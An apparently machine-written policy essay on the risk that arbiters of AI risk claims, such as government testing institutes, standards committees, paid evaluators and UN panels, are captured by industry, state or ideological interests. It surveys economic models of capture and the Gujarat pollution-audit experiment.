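# Capture Risk for the Bodies That Judge AI Risk Claims

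## The arbiters, the coalitions and the meaning of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an organised interest, usually an industry, turns a public body to its own use. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying American railroad, trucking and broadcasting rules, and commentators have since blamed capture for bank failures and oil spills. A body that only reports how dangerous something is, without regulating anyone, can also be captured. Artificial intelligence now has many such bodies. An arbiter of AI risk is a person or organisation whose findings are treated as neutral by people who disagree about the risk. Such a finding can delay a product, win a contract or justify a law, so AI companies, safety campaigners, civil-society groups and governments all have reasons to want findings that favour them.

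### Why AI risk claims go to arbiters

Very few people can check a claim about AI risk. To find out whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester needs chemists, good questions and access to the model, perhaps with its safety filters off. The questions may be too dangerous to publish. Developers hold most of the other evidence (unreleased models, training records, internal test results), and governments hold some as classified intelligence. Even a powerful state has to ask developers for access. According to *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026), a June 2026 executive order gave the director of the National Security Agency and other US security officials authority to review AI models before release, but the order requests the access from the companies.

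Even people who see the evidence disagree about it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that governments need scientific evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Someone therefore has to judge before the data are conclusive, and a judgement based on incomplete data is more open to pressure than a measurement.

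Five kinds of arbiter judge claims about AI risk. Government institutes test models for the state. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Standards committees write the technical specifications that a company can follow to show it obeys the law. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting those for the EU's AI Act. Ethics boards advise a company or government on principles. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which finished its work in 2020, had 52 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Paid evaluators test models under contract or sell the tests. One of them, Scale, published a benchmark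 for chemistry risks, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scientific panels, such as the UN's, review the whole field. Some eminent scientists carry similar weight on their own, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel.

### The coalitions

The groups that compete over these findings can be described using the advocacy coalition framework, which political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised in the 1980s to study policy fights that last a decade or more. Sabatier defines a coalition as people in different positions, such as officials, interest-group leaders and researchers, who share a set of basic values and beliefs about causes and who show "a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time (quoted in full in the textbook chapter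 *Advocacy Coalitions*). Membership depends on belief and coordination, so a lobbyist can belong to the same coalition as a civil servant, a journalist, a professor or someone who works for an arbiter.

*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes coalition members as holding deep values, then core beliefs about the policy in question, then secondary beliefs about details. It hypothesises that people will give up details long before they admit a weakness in their core beliefs. Members also tend to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which the framework calls the "devil shift". Coalitions use technical information against each other. It seldom converts a rival coalition, but it can change policy by changing the minds of policy brokers, the people whose main concern is to contain the conflict and reach a reasonable solution. This gives coalitions a motive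 to target arbiters, because a coalition that cannot persuade its opponents may still win if the brokers trust a finding that favours it.

In AI policy, four groupings matter most.

Developers and investors who want light or uniform rules argue that AI will bring large benefits, that early or conflicting rules would delay them, and that a company cannot sensibly obey fifty different state laws. The White House adopted much of this position in March 2026, when it advised Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", as The Daily Signal reported. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes an "accelerationist coalition" behind the push for federal law to override state law. The coalition spends heavily on lobbying and campaigns.

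The catastrophic-risk safety movement holds that sufficiently capable AI could kill very large numbers of people, that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and that waiting for proof is reckless. Its best-known public act was an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, that asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pay for much of the movement's research and advocacy.

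Groups concerned with present harms point to discrimination, surveillance, exploited workers and injury to children. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts how several researchers in this camp responded to the 2023 letter by arguing that it focused on speculative risks and neglected actual ones. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument, which holds that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from the people AI already hurts. The same paper finds that the two camps work on related problems under different names, such as "transparency" and "interpretability". Some people on the right are also concerned with present harms. In the American debate over a federal framework, conservative activists have been among those pressing for strong protections for children.

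Governments have security or industrial aims. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration has focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules it regards as obstacles. But it also ordered the pre-release security reviews of June 2026. Chinese policy ties AI rules to social stability and technological self-reliance. A government with both aims can push its own testing institute in opposite directions within a year.

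These groupings are looser than coalitions in Sabatier's sense. Weible, Ingold and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions*, list five attributes of a coalition: policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination, resources and stability. Governments as described here lack shared beliefs, and the stability of every grouping is doubtful. *How new issues become polarized* found that legislators supported AI policy across party lines in its early years, when there were no settled coalitions to guide them. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* found two rival coalitions during the Biden years, one wanting minimal regulation and the other stricter controls. Two is a plausible count for a vote in Congress, but it is too coarse for identifying who might influence an arbiter, because the safety movement and the present-harms groups often both want stricter rules but want different findings.

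### The test of capture

The most careful definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Capture happens, on their account, when regulation departs from the public interest again and again, to the benefit of the firms it is meant to control, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture has to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
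- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special one;
- action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Applied to arbiters, capture is a lasting shift in an arbiter's findings or agenda away from its public purpose and towards one interest, caused by that interest's actions.

Each part of the definition of capture is hard to apply to AI, including the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and collected 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came close. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. The problem is easier for arbiters, since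 most have a charter or mandate narrower than "the public interest". One can ask whether a testing institute measured what its mandate required and reported what it found.

Elected governments are allowed to change mandates, though. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters expressly approve is less likely to count as capture than deregulation inside an agency. By the same reasoning, a government that openly rewrites an institute's remit has made a political choice, which people can oppose as such, whereas pressuring the staff while leaving the remit alone is closer to capture.

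Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, which is whether firms knowingly pushed regulation away from the public interest, is harder to apply. Campaigners who think AI may kill everyone do not believe they are doing this, and neither do investors who think delay will hold back new medicines, so a literal reading would catch only people acting in bad faith. A workable version, applied equally to every side, is whether an interested party set out to move the arbiter's findings towards its own position by means that bypass the evidence, such as picking the arbiter's members or withholding access.

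Wei and colleagues do not require intent. They define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Their definition includes cases that the stricter test would miss, such as an evaluator whose staff all trained at the companies they assess and absorbed those companies' assumptions without anyone planning it. Carpenter and Moss concede that their stricter test may miss some capture, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The strict test seems right for accusing a named body of capture, and the broader definition for designing a new body, since a designer need not prove that anyone intends to capture it before guarding against the possibility.

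### What capture is not

Honest persuasion can greatly change an arbiter's views. If a company points out a mistake in an evaluator's test and the evaluator corrects the result, both the company and everyone else benefit. Wei and colleagues stress that industry participation is often desirable because it gives officials expertise they lack. To tell honest persuasion from capture, it helps to ask whether the argument would have worked if a stranger had made it, and whether the other side could see it and reply.

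A lack of capacity looks much like capture. In November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Such silence could come from political pressure or from a small office without a head, and an observer cannot tell which from the silence alone. Ordinary error is even more common. A test with poorly written questions can underrate a model no matter who funds it.

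For these reasons, a finding that pleases one side does not by itself show capture. On a disputed risk, every finding pleases somebody. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". Suppose an honest evaluator would clear 80 of every 100 models and a captured one 95. A single clearance then raises the odds of capture by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2. A change in the findings when the payer changes and the models stay the same would be much better evidence.

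A motive for capture does not show that capture has occurred. In September 2026, International Business Times reported in *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* that companies whose leaders were publicly calling for slower development had held private talks about a new body. These companies have an obvious interest in a lenient body but also an interest in a credible one, and the talks do not settle which they would build. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising against repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it shows only what one interested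 observer predicted.

Olney's reasoning explains why a weak arbiter can be worth more to a company than no arbiter. Carpenter and Moss separate weak capture, where the public still gains on balance from the regulation, from strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or a wholly new arrangement. They think most real cases are weak. An arbiter can fall into strong capture more easily than a regulator because its whole value lies in being believed. A regulator under industry influence may still inspect some factories, but a testing institute whose clearances mean nothing leaves people worse informed than they would be without it.

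### Industry, state and ideological capture

Industry capture, meaning capture by the companies being judged, does not always lead to lenience. In the older economic theory, large firms wanted strict rules that would keep newcomers out, and a large AI developer could gain in the same way from a finding that only a few firms can handle powerful models safely. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, corrosive capture, and they think it has been the more common worry of recent decades. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak regulation or none, and most did not think that capture had already happened in American AI policy.

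State capture is capture by the government in power. A government can want a risk played down, to protect a national industry, or played up, to justify control over it. It rarely needs money for this because it appoints the arbiters' officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which is relevant to this power of appointment.

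Ideological capture is capture by a movement with a fixed view of the risk. Carpenter and Moss allow for it in a footnote, where they note that unions or activists may value safety or the environment more highly than the public does and may bend regulation accordingly. In AI, the fixed view can be that catastrophe is likely, that talk of catastrophe is a marketing trick, or that all regulation is harmful.

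The directions of capture overlap in practice. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, charged that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. Someone who accepts the charge could call it industry capture, because of the donors' investments, or ideological capture, because of their views on AI safety. The ties alone don't establish either kind, which would require evidence that the panel's findings changed and that the donors did something to change them.

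Two mechanisms serve any of these interests. Information capture is influence that one side gains because the arbiter depends on it for data, access or expertise. Evaluators are exposed to it because a developer can always give fewer people access. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their dismissals could discourage staff from working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Cultural capture works through shared background, friendship and status. It is the hardest to prove because the people it influences may not notice it.

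### Honest brokers and issue advocates

An arbiter can also take sides without being captured. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2007) describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist stays out of the decision. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to a single one. An honest broker sets out the options and may add new ones, which Pielke compares to a travel website that shows the flights and lets the traveller choose. Pielke calls advocacy "a noble role in any democracy" but objects to stealth advocacy, where an expert pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science.

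Stealth advocacy differs from capture in its cause. A panel whose members arrive with strong opinions and write them up as findings has failed at its job, but it has been captured only if an outside interest got them appointed. The same person may also hold several roles openly. Bengio engaged in issue advocacy when he signed the 2023 pause letter, and he now co-chairs a panel whose task is arbitration. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch of the panel's preliminary report that the forces driving AI forward will not deliver its benefits. She may be correct, but this is a political judgement that no test of a model could confirm.

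In a later essay under the same title, Pielke argues that a single person can hardly manage arbitration or honest brokering on a heated issue, and that committees with real authority and links to policymakers do it best. Such a committee still has to balance competing demands. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that governments want assessments that take account of politics while scientists need freedom from it, and that panels that lose that balance lose their authority.

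### Six safeguards

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more expertise in government and civil society, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and wider access to policymaking. For arbiters, such proposals come down to six points of design:

- Who pays: whether the party under judgement funds the arbiter, or the money comes from a source that it cannot cut off.
- Who selects: whether an interested party chooses the arbiter, its members or its chair.
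- Who can dismiss: whether anyone can remove the arbiter or its staff for an unwelcome finding.
- Who can publish: whether the arbiter can release its results without the permission of a company or a minister.
- Disclosure of interests: whether outsiders can see the members' funding, shareholdings and past employers.
- Balanced membership: whether rival coalitions all have seats, so that none can write the findings alone.

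## Economic models of how an arbiter is captured

Each of the six safeguards rests on an assumption about why an arbiter would bend its findings. Economists have explored several possible reasons using simplified mathematical models in which every party pursues its own interest. The models reach different conclusions about which safeguards work, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether the arbiter can hide or invent evidence and whether anyone on the losing side is organised enough to object.

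### Concentrated benefits

The economist George Stigler began this line of work in 1971 with *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The common view had been that governments regulate to correct market failures. Scholars now cite the article for the idea of "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

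Stigler treated regulation as something politicians supply in return for votes and money. His account of who wins came from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that members of a smaller group have more reason to organise because each gets a larger share of any gain. Suppose a lenient finding is worth $50 million to one company and costs 100 million people a dollar each. The public loses twice what the company gains, but each person has little reason to contest a one-dollar loss.

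Stigler's argument implies that an arbiter will tend to favour whoever has the most concentrated stake. In AI that is usually a developer, but it can also be a campaign backed by a few donors with strong convictions. The argument offers little guidance on how to design an arbiter, however. As ProMarket notes, Stigler treated regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it, and the state as a single actor. If the politicians who create an arbiter are serving the industry, no rule about the arbiter's funding will help much.

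### An arbiter that can hide evidence

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated the arbiter from the government it reports to. Their 1988 paper, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, which became a journal article in 1991, models a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. An efficient firm can pass itself off as inefficient, collect the more generous terms and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It can show Congress the proof or hide it and claim to have found nothing, but it cannot invent proof.

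The firm therefore has a reason to buy the agency's silence. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon and list other means of influence: future jobs, friendships, freedom from public criticism by the industry, and pressure through elected officials whose campaigns the industry supports. These are wasteful ways to pay someone, so in the model, giving the agency $1 worth of value costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is the waste. The waste grows when the law threatens punishment or when the officials care about public service.

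Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus for reports that hurt the firm. The bonus has to be at least the firm's stake divided by (1 + λ), since that is the most a bribe from the firm can be worth to the agency. To reduce the bonuses, Congress also shrinks the stake by offering terms under which efficient firms earn less. Those terms weaken the firm's incentive to cut costs. These measures prevent bribery, but the public still funds the bonuses and loses some of the firm's cost savings. Laffont and Tirole therefore call attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg", with the defensive rules making up the larger part.

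Two of their results are counterintuitive. A firm can suffer from its own power, because Congress leaves less to gain for a firm that can easily buy the agency's silence. Opposing groups also do not necessarily balance each other. In one version, a factory pollutes and environmentalists want it to produce less. Congress orders less output when it is uninformed, so both the firm and the environmentalists sometimes gain from the agency's silence, and their pressures on the agency add up. Something similar could happen with AI if a company preferred an inconclusive report to a bad one, while campaigners preferred an inconclusive report to a clean one.

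For an arbiter of AI risk, the model supports four measures:

- Reward inconvenient findings, or at least make sure they cost the arbiter nothing.
- Make favours harder to deliver, for example with waiting periods before staff can join a company they have tested.
- Lower the stakes of any single finding, so that a result moves a developer one step up a scale of precautions instead of deciding whether it may release a product at all.
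- Publish results automatically, which removes the option of silence.

Waiting periods may matter more than the model implies. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) compares capture through secret favours with capture through jobs. A secret favour depends on a promise that no court will enforce, so an official may doubt the promise and refuse. A company can hire a friendly official openly, and later officials then see that cooperation is rewarded.

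The model's weakest assumption is that Congress wants only what is good for society, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification". The model leaves out state capture because Congress designs the arbiter's incentives but has no interest of its own in the finding.

### Competing pressure groups

Gary Becker's 1983 article, *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, gives a more optimistic account of rivalry. In its model, one group wants a subsidy that another has to pay for through taxes. Both spend money and effort on political pressure, and one group's gain in influence is the other's loss. A group's success depends on how effectively it applies pressure compared with its rival, including how well it keeps its own members from leaving the work to others.

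Becker's main result is that, other things being equal, wasteful policies meet stronger opposition than efficient ones. Taxes and subsidies distort behaviour, so the taxed group loses more than a dollar for every dollar the other side receives. This gap widens as the transfer grows, which gives the losers more reason to resist.

Becker's model suggests that a badly wrong finding by an arbiter should provoke the most resistance, because it hurts some people far more than it helps others. Balanced membership would then do much to keep an arbiter honest. But people can resist only if they know they are being hurt. Becker's groups understand the effects of the policies they fight over, whereas the losers in Laffont and Tirole's model never see the evidence the agency hid. People whom a misjudged AI system would injure in five years are in a worse position still, because they cannot yet know that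 they will be hurt.

According to Martimort and Semenov, models based on hidden information tend to neglect competition between groups and may overstate the government's power to commit itself to a design. They also say that models of competing groups do not explain where the groups' influence comes from.

### Shopping for a favourable finding

An arbiter that sells its findings faces another pressure, which *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) modelled after highly rated mortgage products collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In the model, an issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency gets an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. Sophisticated investors allow for this conflict of interest, while trusting investors take ratings at face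 value. If a product with an inflated rating defaults, investors find out that the rating was inflated and the agency loses its future business.

In a simple model, a rating agency inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. That damage is the chance that a product it privately judged bad is in fact bad, times the chance that a bad product defaults, times the value of the agency's future profits. This deterrent is weak when harms are rare. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for clearing an AI model, is right 90% of the time when it judges a model dangerous, and works in a field where one dangerous model in a hundred causes visible harm. Its chance of being caught after a false clearance is 0.9%, so it would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than $111 million in future profits, which is a lot for a small firm.

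Competition makes matters worse under a wide range of conditions. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer two chances at a good rating and the option of buying only the better one. This problem arises even when every evaluator is honest. If each evaluator has an independent 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model, a developer that can try two of them and publish only the result it likes has a 36% chance of getting a clean report on a dangerous model (1 − 0.8²). With three evaluators, the chance is 49%.

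Bolton and colleagues also show that agencies inflate ratings more for large or repeat customers and during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer. Both conditions seem to apply to paid AI evaluation, where a few developers commission most of the work and a large audience cannot check the results.

The proposed remedies have to be adopted together. If the issuer pays before it sees the rating, the agency no longer gains by inflating it. The issuer can still go to another agency and keep the first rating private, so every rating an issuer requests must also be made public. An agency guaranteed its fee also has less reason to invest in good analysis, so someone has to check its methods. An AI testing rule that required payment in advance but let the developer decide whether to publish the results would solve only part of the problem.

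### Paid partisans and neutral investigators

The models so far assume that everyone should want a neutral arbiter. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two openly partisan investigators can gather more evidence than one neutral investigator for the same money.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model clearly. A decision-maker must choose between moving one way, moving the other way or leaving things as they are. There may be evidence for each move, and finding it takes effort that the decision-maker cannot observe. Evidence is hard to write into a contract, so pay has to depend on the decision. If a single investigator searches both sides and finds strong evidence for both moves, the evidence cancels out, the decision-maker leaves things as they are, and the investigator looks just like someone who did no work.

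Some invented numbers show the effect. Let each search cost $100,000 and have a 30% chance of finding something.

In this example, each search costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding evidence. A neutral investigator who searches only one side changes the decision 30% of the time. One who searches both sides finds evidence on exactly one side, and so changes the decision, 42% of the time. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, it takes a bonus of about $833,000 for changing the decision to make that search worthwhile, and the expected payment is $350,000. Two advocates, each paid only if the decision goes their way, would do the same two searches for less. An advocate who searches wins 21% of the time, so a bonus of about $476,000 covers the cost of each search, and expected payments to the two total $200,000. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second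 search would not make the neutral investigator any more likely to change the decision, so no bonus of this kind would work.

A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the result to contracts that pay for the information itself, and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial experts. AI risk has plenty of willing partisans, since developers and safety campaigners care about the outcome before anyone pays them. The argument therefore favours giving each coalition the money and access to make its best case to a panel, rather than asking each panel member to be neutral.

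Two of Beniers and colleagues' assumptions are good reasons for caution: that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, and that the two searches are equally likely to succeed. A developer can search its own unreleased model, but its critics often cannot, which makes the investigation one-sided. Advocates also need a judge, who could be captured.

Beniers and colleagues find that if both advocates search at once and one succeeds early, the other may give up because it can no longer win. Having one side search first, then setting the other's reward based on the result, keeps both searching at lower cost but takes longer. A review in which the developer submits its safety case and a funded critic then attacks it has this structure.

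### Influence without payment

In the models above someone always offers the arbiter something of value. Two legal scholars describe routes that need no offer.

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) concerns American rule-making, where agencies must consider the comments they receive and courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one. Nothing discourages a well-funded party from sending thousands of pages of technical material. Agency staff spend their time answering it, and groups with small budgets drop out because they cannot keep up. Wagner calls this information capture, and it can happen even when every page is accurate.

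An AI evaluator's dependence on a developer for access has a similar effect. The evaluator may accept the developer's own test results because repeating the tests would be slow and expensive. This saves the evaluator effort and spares the developer a closer look, and the two need never discuss it. Disclosing interests does little against either problem, and requiring everything to be published could increase the flood of submissions. The remedies are limits on what parties may submit, a duty to summarise it, staff who can run their own tests, and a legal right of access.

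In his chapter on cultural capture in Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, James Kwak argues that regulators are more open to arguments from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, and people they know. Kwak was writing about bank regulators, but all three influences also apply to people who judge AI risk. An evaluator's staff may have such ties from past jobs in the industry, from fellowships and friendships in the AI safety movement, or from careers in national security. Each background makes some claims seem like common sense and others seem like something only an outsider would believe.

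Penalties for lying are useless here, because the arbiter believes what it reports. A mixed membership should help more, provided that the members come from different circles. Experts who have different employers but trained in the same graduate programme are less diverse than they appear.

### A worked example

The bargaining in these models can be put into one sum. All the figures here are invented.

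An arbiter finds that a developer's model has a dangerous capability, and suppressing the finding is worth $50 million to the developer. The developer can reward the arbiter with repeat business, future jobs and continued access, but each dollar it gives up this way is worth only 10 cents to the arbiter (in Laffont and Tirole's terms, λ is 9). Suppression is therefore worth up to $5 million to the arbiter. There is a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost the arbiter $10 million, so the expected penalty is $2 million. A purely self-interested arbiter would therefore gain up to $3 million by staying silent.

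Suppression pays whenever

stake × conversion rate > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

With the other numbers fixed, exposure deters the arbiter only if its probability exceeds 50%, because half of $10 million is $5 million. Reaching that probability would take something like routine re-testing by a second body. Alternatively, the conversion rate must fall below 4 cents, because 4% of $50 million is the $2 million that the arbiter already expects to lose. Random assignment of arbiters would lower the rate because repeat business could no longer serve as a reward. Whether the rate would fall far enough depends on the other rewards. If repeat business accounts for 7 of the 10 cents, 3 remain and the arbiter reports the danger. If it accounts for 4, the arbiter still suppresses the finding, because future jobs and access are worth the remaining 6 cents.

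Moderate versions of both measures can work in combination. With exposure at 30% and the rate at 5 cents, suppression is worth $2.5 million but costs $3 million. A bonus of more than $3 million for reporting the danger would also work, but it would tempt the arbiter to report dangers that don't exist.

The model can also include a rival coalition that gains $40 million from a danger finding. At the same conversion rate of 10 cents on the dollar, that finding is worth $4 million to the arbiter. In this example, a false alarm carries the same 20% risk of a $10 million loss as a suppressed danger.

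| The model is | Who presses the arbiter | Value of an honest finding | Value of a false finding, after $2m expected penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Developer only | $0 | $3m | Danger suppressed |
| Dangerous | Developer and rival | $4m | $3m | Danger reported |
| Safe | Rival only | $0 | $2m | False alarm |
| Safe | Rival and developer | $5m | $2m | Model cleared |

The rival deters suppression, and it also means exposure can be relied on when its chance exceeds 10%, down from 50%. But the same coalition buys a false alarm when nobody organised opposes it. A large developer would oppose it, while a university group or a small company that releases its models for free might have only $5 million at stake, which is worth $500,000 to the arbiter, too little to stop the false alarm.

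Balanced membership is a poor protection when a company and a government want the same answer. Suppose the government also wants the danger suppressed, to protect a national industry, and can make silence worth another $2 million to the arbiter. Suppression is then worth $5 million after the penalty, compared with $4 million for honesty, so the arbiter hides the danger despite the rival.

Whether an arbiter can raise a false alarm depends on the kind of evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's main model, the agency can hide proof but not invent it, so a group that wants a false alarm cannot get one by bribing the agency. A transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon is close to that kind of proof. A judgement that a capability "could provide meaningful help" to a terrorist is much softer evidence, and an arbiter could overstate or understate the risk.

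### Incentives for private regulators of AI

At least one model, from *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), deals with AI directly. It represents a proposal under which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet the targets. Each regulator chooses whether to pay for high-quality testing, which in the main scenario catches unsafe companies 60% of the time, or to offer low-quality testing, which catches none. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. In the simulations, 50 regulators and 50 companies gradually copy whichever strategies earn more.

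Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. This fails because companies behave safely when the regulator is good at catching them. The good regulator then earns nothing and stops investing in detection, and the companies become unsafe again. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator and takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. Good regulators then keep their payment when companies behave safely, and many keep investing.

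The bounty's failure in Bova and colleagues' model appears to contradict Laffont and Tirole, whose bonus for damaging reports is a kind of bounty. But Laffont and Tirole's firm cannot change its type, while Bova and colleagues' companies choose how to behave after assessing the regulator. The bounty's failure therefore seems more relevant to safety practices, which a developer can change. Laffont and Tirole's result fits a capability that a model already has.

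Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model capture or claim to solve it. They expect companies to pay more to regulators the companies think will be lenient. They also warn that if being first to market is valuable enough, the rewards companies offer for approval could outweigh any government payment.

The worked example shows how large that gap could be. In the model, the government's payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing, which doesn't depend on the size of a developer's stake. The main simulations set the payment at 1.2 times that cost. If good testing costs an extra $1 million, a regulator stands to lose $1.2 million by missing something, while the developer's favours are worth $5 million. The payoffs also assume that the government always discovers what a regulator missed, which is a 100% chance of exposure in the example's terms. Bova and colleagues do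 say that the scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently, and they think a company would struggle to collude with most of a large number of regulators. Under Bolton and colleagues' assumptions, though, a company with many regulators to choose from needs only one.

### The missing numbers

These results all depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. The developer's stake is the easiest to estimate, since the cost of a delayed release shows up in revenue. It is much harder to estimate the rate at which a developer can turn that stake into benefits for an arbiter, because jobs, access and goodwill have no price. That rate probably differs between a government institute, whose staff might be thinking about their next employer, and a paid evaluator that needs its contract renewed next year.

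The chance of exposure may be the most uncertain number, and it may differ between the two kinds of error. A false clearance can come to light when the model does harm, although a rare catastrophe would expose the error only after terrible damage. A false alarm that keeps a model off the market may never come to light, because nobody sees what the model would have done. If so, the worked example understates the risk of capture by a coalition that wants alarms. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected penalty for a false alarm falls from $2 million to $500,000, and the developer's stake must exceed $35 million, rather than $20 million, for its own pressure to prevent one.

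Economists can check whether credit ratings and arbitration awards vary with who pays, because they can compare ratings with bond defaults and arbitrators leave a record of awards. AI evaluators have no comparable series of findings yet.

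## Experiments on auditors and experts paid by one side

When a company's auditor gives it a clean report, the payment may have swayed the auditor, or the company may have chosen a lenient one, and the record looks the same either way. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses. Lawyers look for psychologists who seem likely to support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, so a gap between the two sides' experts in real trials does not show that working for a side changed anyone's mind. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the same point, noting that studies of actual cases can show that experts are partial but not why.

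Researchers can separate the two explanations by assigning auditors or experts to clients at random. With enough people, chance makes the groups alike in skill, temperament and opinion, so a clear difference in their findings must come from the client. But random assignment also prevents clients from choosing whom to hire, and that choice adds to the bias in real life. In that respect, experiments understate how biased paid experts are.

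### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The largest such experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

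The scheme's rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to plants and auditors, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

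Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
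- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Forty-two audit firms worked on these plants in the first year and 34 in the second. Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Approximate results from that final round, for all pollutants together, were:

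| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 16 to 31 percentage points.

Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of re-checks. In their false readings, the auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' readings still fell in that band, compared with 14% of re-checks.

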